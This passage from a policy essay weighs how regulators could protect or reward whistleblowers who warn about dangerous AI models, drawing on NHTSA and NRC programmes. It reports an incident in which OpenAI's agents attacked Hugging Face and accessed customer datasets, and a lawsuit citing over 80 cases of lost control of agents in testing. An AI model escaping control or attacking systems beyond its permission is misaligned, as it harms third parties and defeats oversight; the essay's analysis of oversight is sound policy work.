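She would have had difficulty deciding where to report. If her job involved managing serious risks, she could have gone to California's attorney general under SB 53, but she would have needed reasonable cause to foresee a catastrophe, and the actual attack came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). She would have had a stronger claim to protection if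 she could show that the tests broke OpenAI's published safety framework. New York's law might have protected a worker there who warned the company first, if a court accepted that a cyberattack endangered public safety. The EU's protection for reports under the AI Act began only in August.

The attorney general would also have had little time. A tip on May 26 would have arrived 46 days before the break-in began, and one on June 27 only 14 days before. Outside confirmation can be fairly quick when a company cooperates. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to form their own view of the agents' behaviour for the non-profit evaluator METR (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). A full investigation of why a model misbehaved could take weeks or months and would need deep access, according to The Decoder's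 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Even after the attack, informed people disagreed about how predictable it had been. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called it "entirely foreseeable", but one of METR's investigators titled a Planned Obsolescence blog post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The investigator was an outsider, and staff with access to the logs might still have foreseen it. But an official would struggle to judge a forecast of an attack if experts can't agree afterwards on how predictable it was.

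Boone (2026) explains in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state's lawsuit, filed on November 16, alleges deception and a public nuisance and does not rest on a law against dangerous models. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. An employee with the longer list would have had something an official could check. However, the gap between the two numbers does not by itself establish deception, because the US has no general duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour. The list would have been most useful alongside a public statement that it contradicted.

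### How car and nuclear regulators check warnings

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has paid a large award for a report about physical danger. NHTSA's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award* describes a Hyundai employee in South Korea who raised concerns inside the company, which rebuffed them. In August 2016 the employee brought the agency documents about engines that could stall and, in severe cases, catch fire. Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had given the agency inaccurate information and delayed recalls of more than 1.6 million vehicles. In 2020 they agreed to penalties of $210 million over the delays.

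The employee received $24.3 million in November 2021, the maximum 30% of the $81 million the government had collected. The employee had asked for $41.1 million, counting money the companies had agreed to spend on safety improvements. NHTSA refused because the law allows awards only from money the government collects. The same rule would create a conflict in AI, because the settlement that best protects the public might be one that makes a developer spend heavily on safety, and that spending would not count toward the whistleblower's award.

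The penalties were for the companies' failure to recall vehicles promptly and report accurately, not for the dangerous engine itself. Carmakers have a legal duty to do both, and investigators could examine broken engines and compare internal records with official reports. AI regulators have less to work with. SB 53 has no equivalent of a recall for a model that has not yet hurt anyone, and an award of 30% of its maximum penalty would be about an eightieth of the Hyundai award.

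The case shows that an insider's documents can expose a safety problem, but not that the prospect of an award led the insider to report. Congress had created the programme in 2015, so an award was possible, but the agency had never paid one. It did not issue its final rule until December 2024, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024).

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offers better evidence on the quality of reports because it publishes how many concerns prove true. Nuclear workers have legal protection against retaliation but no comparable award programme. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 counts 261 allegations, each of which can contain several concerns.

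| Type of concern | Substantiated, 2020–2024 average | Substantiated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | About 22% | 18% |
| Nuclear materials | About 47% | 39%, with some cases still open |

Regulators can evidently run a useful safety programme even if most concerns are not confirmed. An unconfirmed concern may still be true. The confirmation rates also don't measure only employees' accuracy, since companies submitted 48% of the concerns about deliberate or reckless violations in 2024. Concerns about materials may be easier to check, because some involve radioactive products for sale on the internet.

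The NRC also learns from patterns in reports. A high number from one plant can mean that workers are afraid to raise problems with their managers. The NRC confirmed that this was true in the operations department of the Saint Lucie nuclear plant in Florida. Several vague warnings from workers at one AI developer might justify a visit, even if no single warning would.

The regulator has been slower to resolve retaliation claims. In 2024, 41% of reactor workers' claims passed its first test, which is whether the facts reasonably suggest retaliation. By the end of April 2025, it had confirmed none of the 2024 claims, though most of those that warranted investigation were still open.

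Nuclear plants operate under licences with detailed requirements, and the NRC has inspectors based at them. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) counts 71 escalated (more serious) enforcement actions by the agency in 2025, though not all began with an allegation. The NRC also publishes monthly lists that separate substantiated allegations from those that led to a regulatory response. AI regulators could use the same distinction to record that a warning was accurate even if the company had broken no rule.

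A regulator would first need people who could check the reports. METR's visit took up to 18 person-days on site. If an AI regulator received 200 reports a year and each took 18 person-days to check, it would need about 16 full-time investigators. Quick checks could settle many reports, but a hostile company could make others take much longer.

### Three ways to reward or protect a warning

**A share of penalties** works best for false statements and export violations. Luskin notes that Congress usually offers awards only when it sets standards for an industry, and it has set none for AI. Existing penalties may also be a poor basis for an award. California is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, and a 30% share would be $120,000. The total could be much higher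 if the court counted every misled customer as a separate violation, but an employee could not know in advance whether it would.

This design tempts employees to present a disagreement about safety as fraud, or to wait until a danger becomes a violation. An agency could require employees to identify the exact statement or rule at issue and supply a record that conflicts with it. It could also compare the date of the report with the date the employee first saw the record, and reduce the award for delay, as the SEC does.

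**A fixed payment from a public fund** could reward a warning when nobody has broken a rule. Congress could finance it from general taxation or a levy on developers. The payments might have to be large. In the earlier example, an engineer entitled to double back pay that included her equity still faced an expected cost of $167,100. If her concern were as likely to be confirmed as the average reactor concern (22%), the payment would have to be about $760,000 to cover that cost. If 44 of 200 concerns were confirmed each year, the fund would pay out about $33 million annually.

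A fund would also attract forecasts too vague to disprove and premature alarms about odd test results. A tester might provoke a model into misbehaving and then report it. The agency could require a dated claim that names the model, the test and the relevant logs, and have independent staff repeat the test with the original settings. It should pay for confirmed facts rather than for harm, so that nobody gains by waiting for a disaster. But if officials cannot tell good warnings from bad ones, then under the earlier model of false reports, no payment will attract only honest employees.

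**Protection alone** requires less of officials, because an employee can deserve protection even if her warning turns out to be wrong. It will bring sincere mistakes and disputes about uncertain research. It may also attract employees who expect to lose their jobs and report something to make dismissal harder, as some participants did in the laboratory experiment on protection. New York's broad standard could also let in minor complaints. Ali describes a court that let a flight attendant proceed with a claim over an allergic reaction to her uniform.

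An agency could ask what the employee had seen, whether colleagues or logs supported her account, and whether she complained before or after managers began to criticise her work. Suspicious timing would justify checking the report more closely but not ignoring it, because an employee with a selfish motive can still be right about the danger.

Protecting whistleblowers is the safest first step for warnings about legal but dangerous models. A fixed payment would make more sense once an agency had published several years of substantiation rates and shown that independent experts usually agreed with its decisions.
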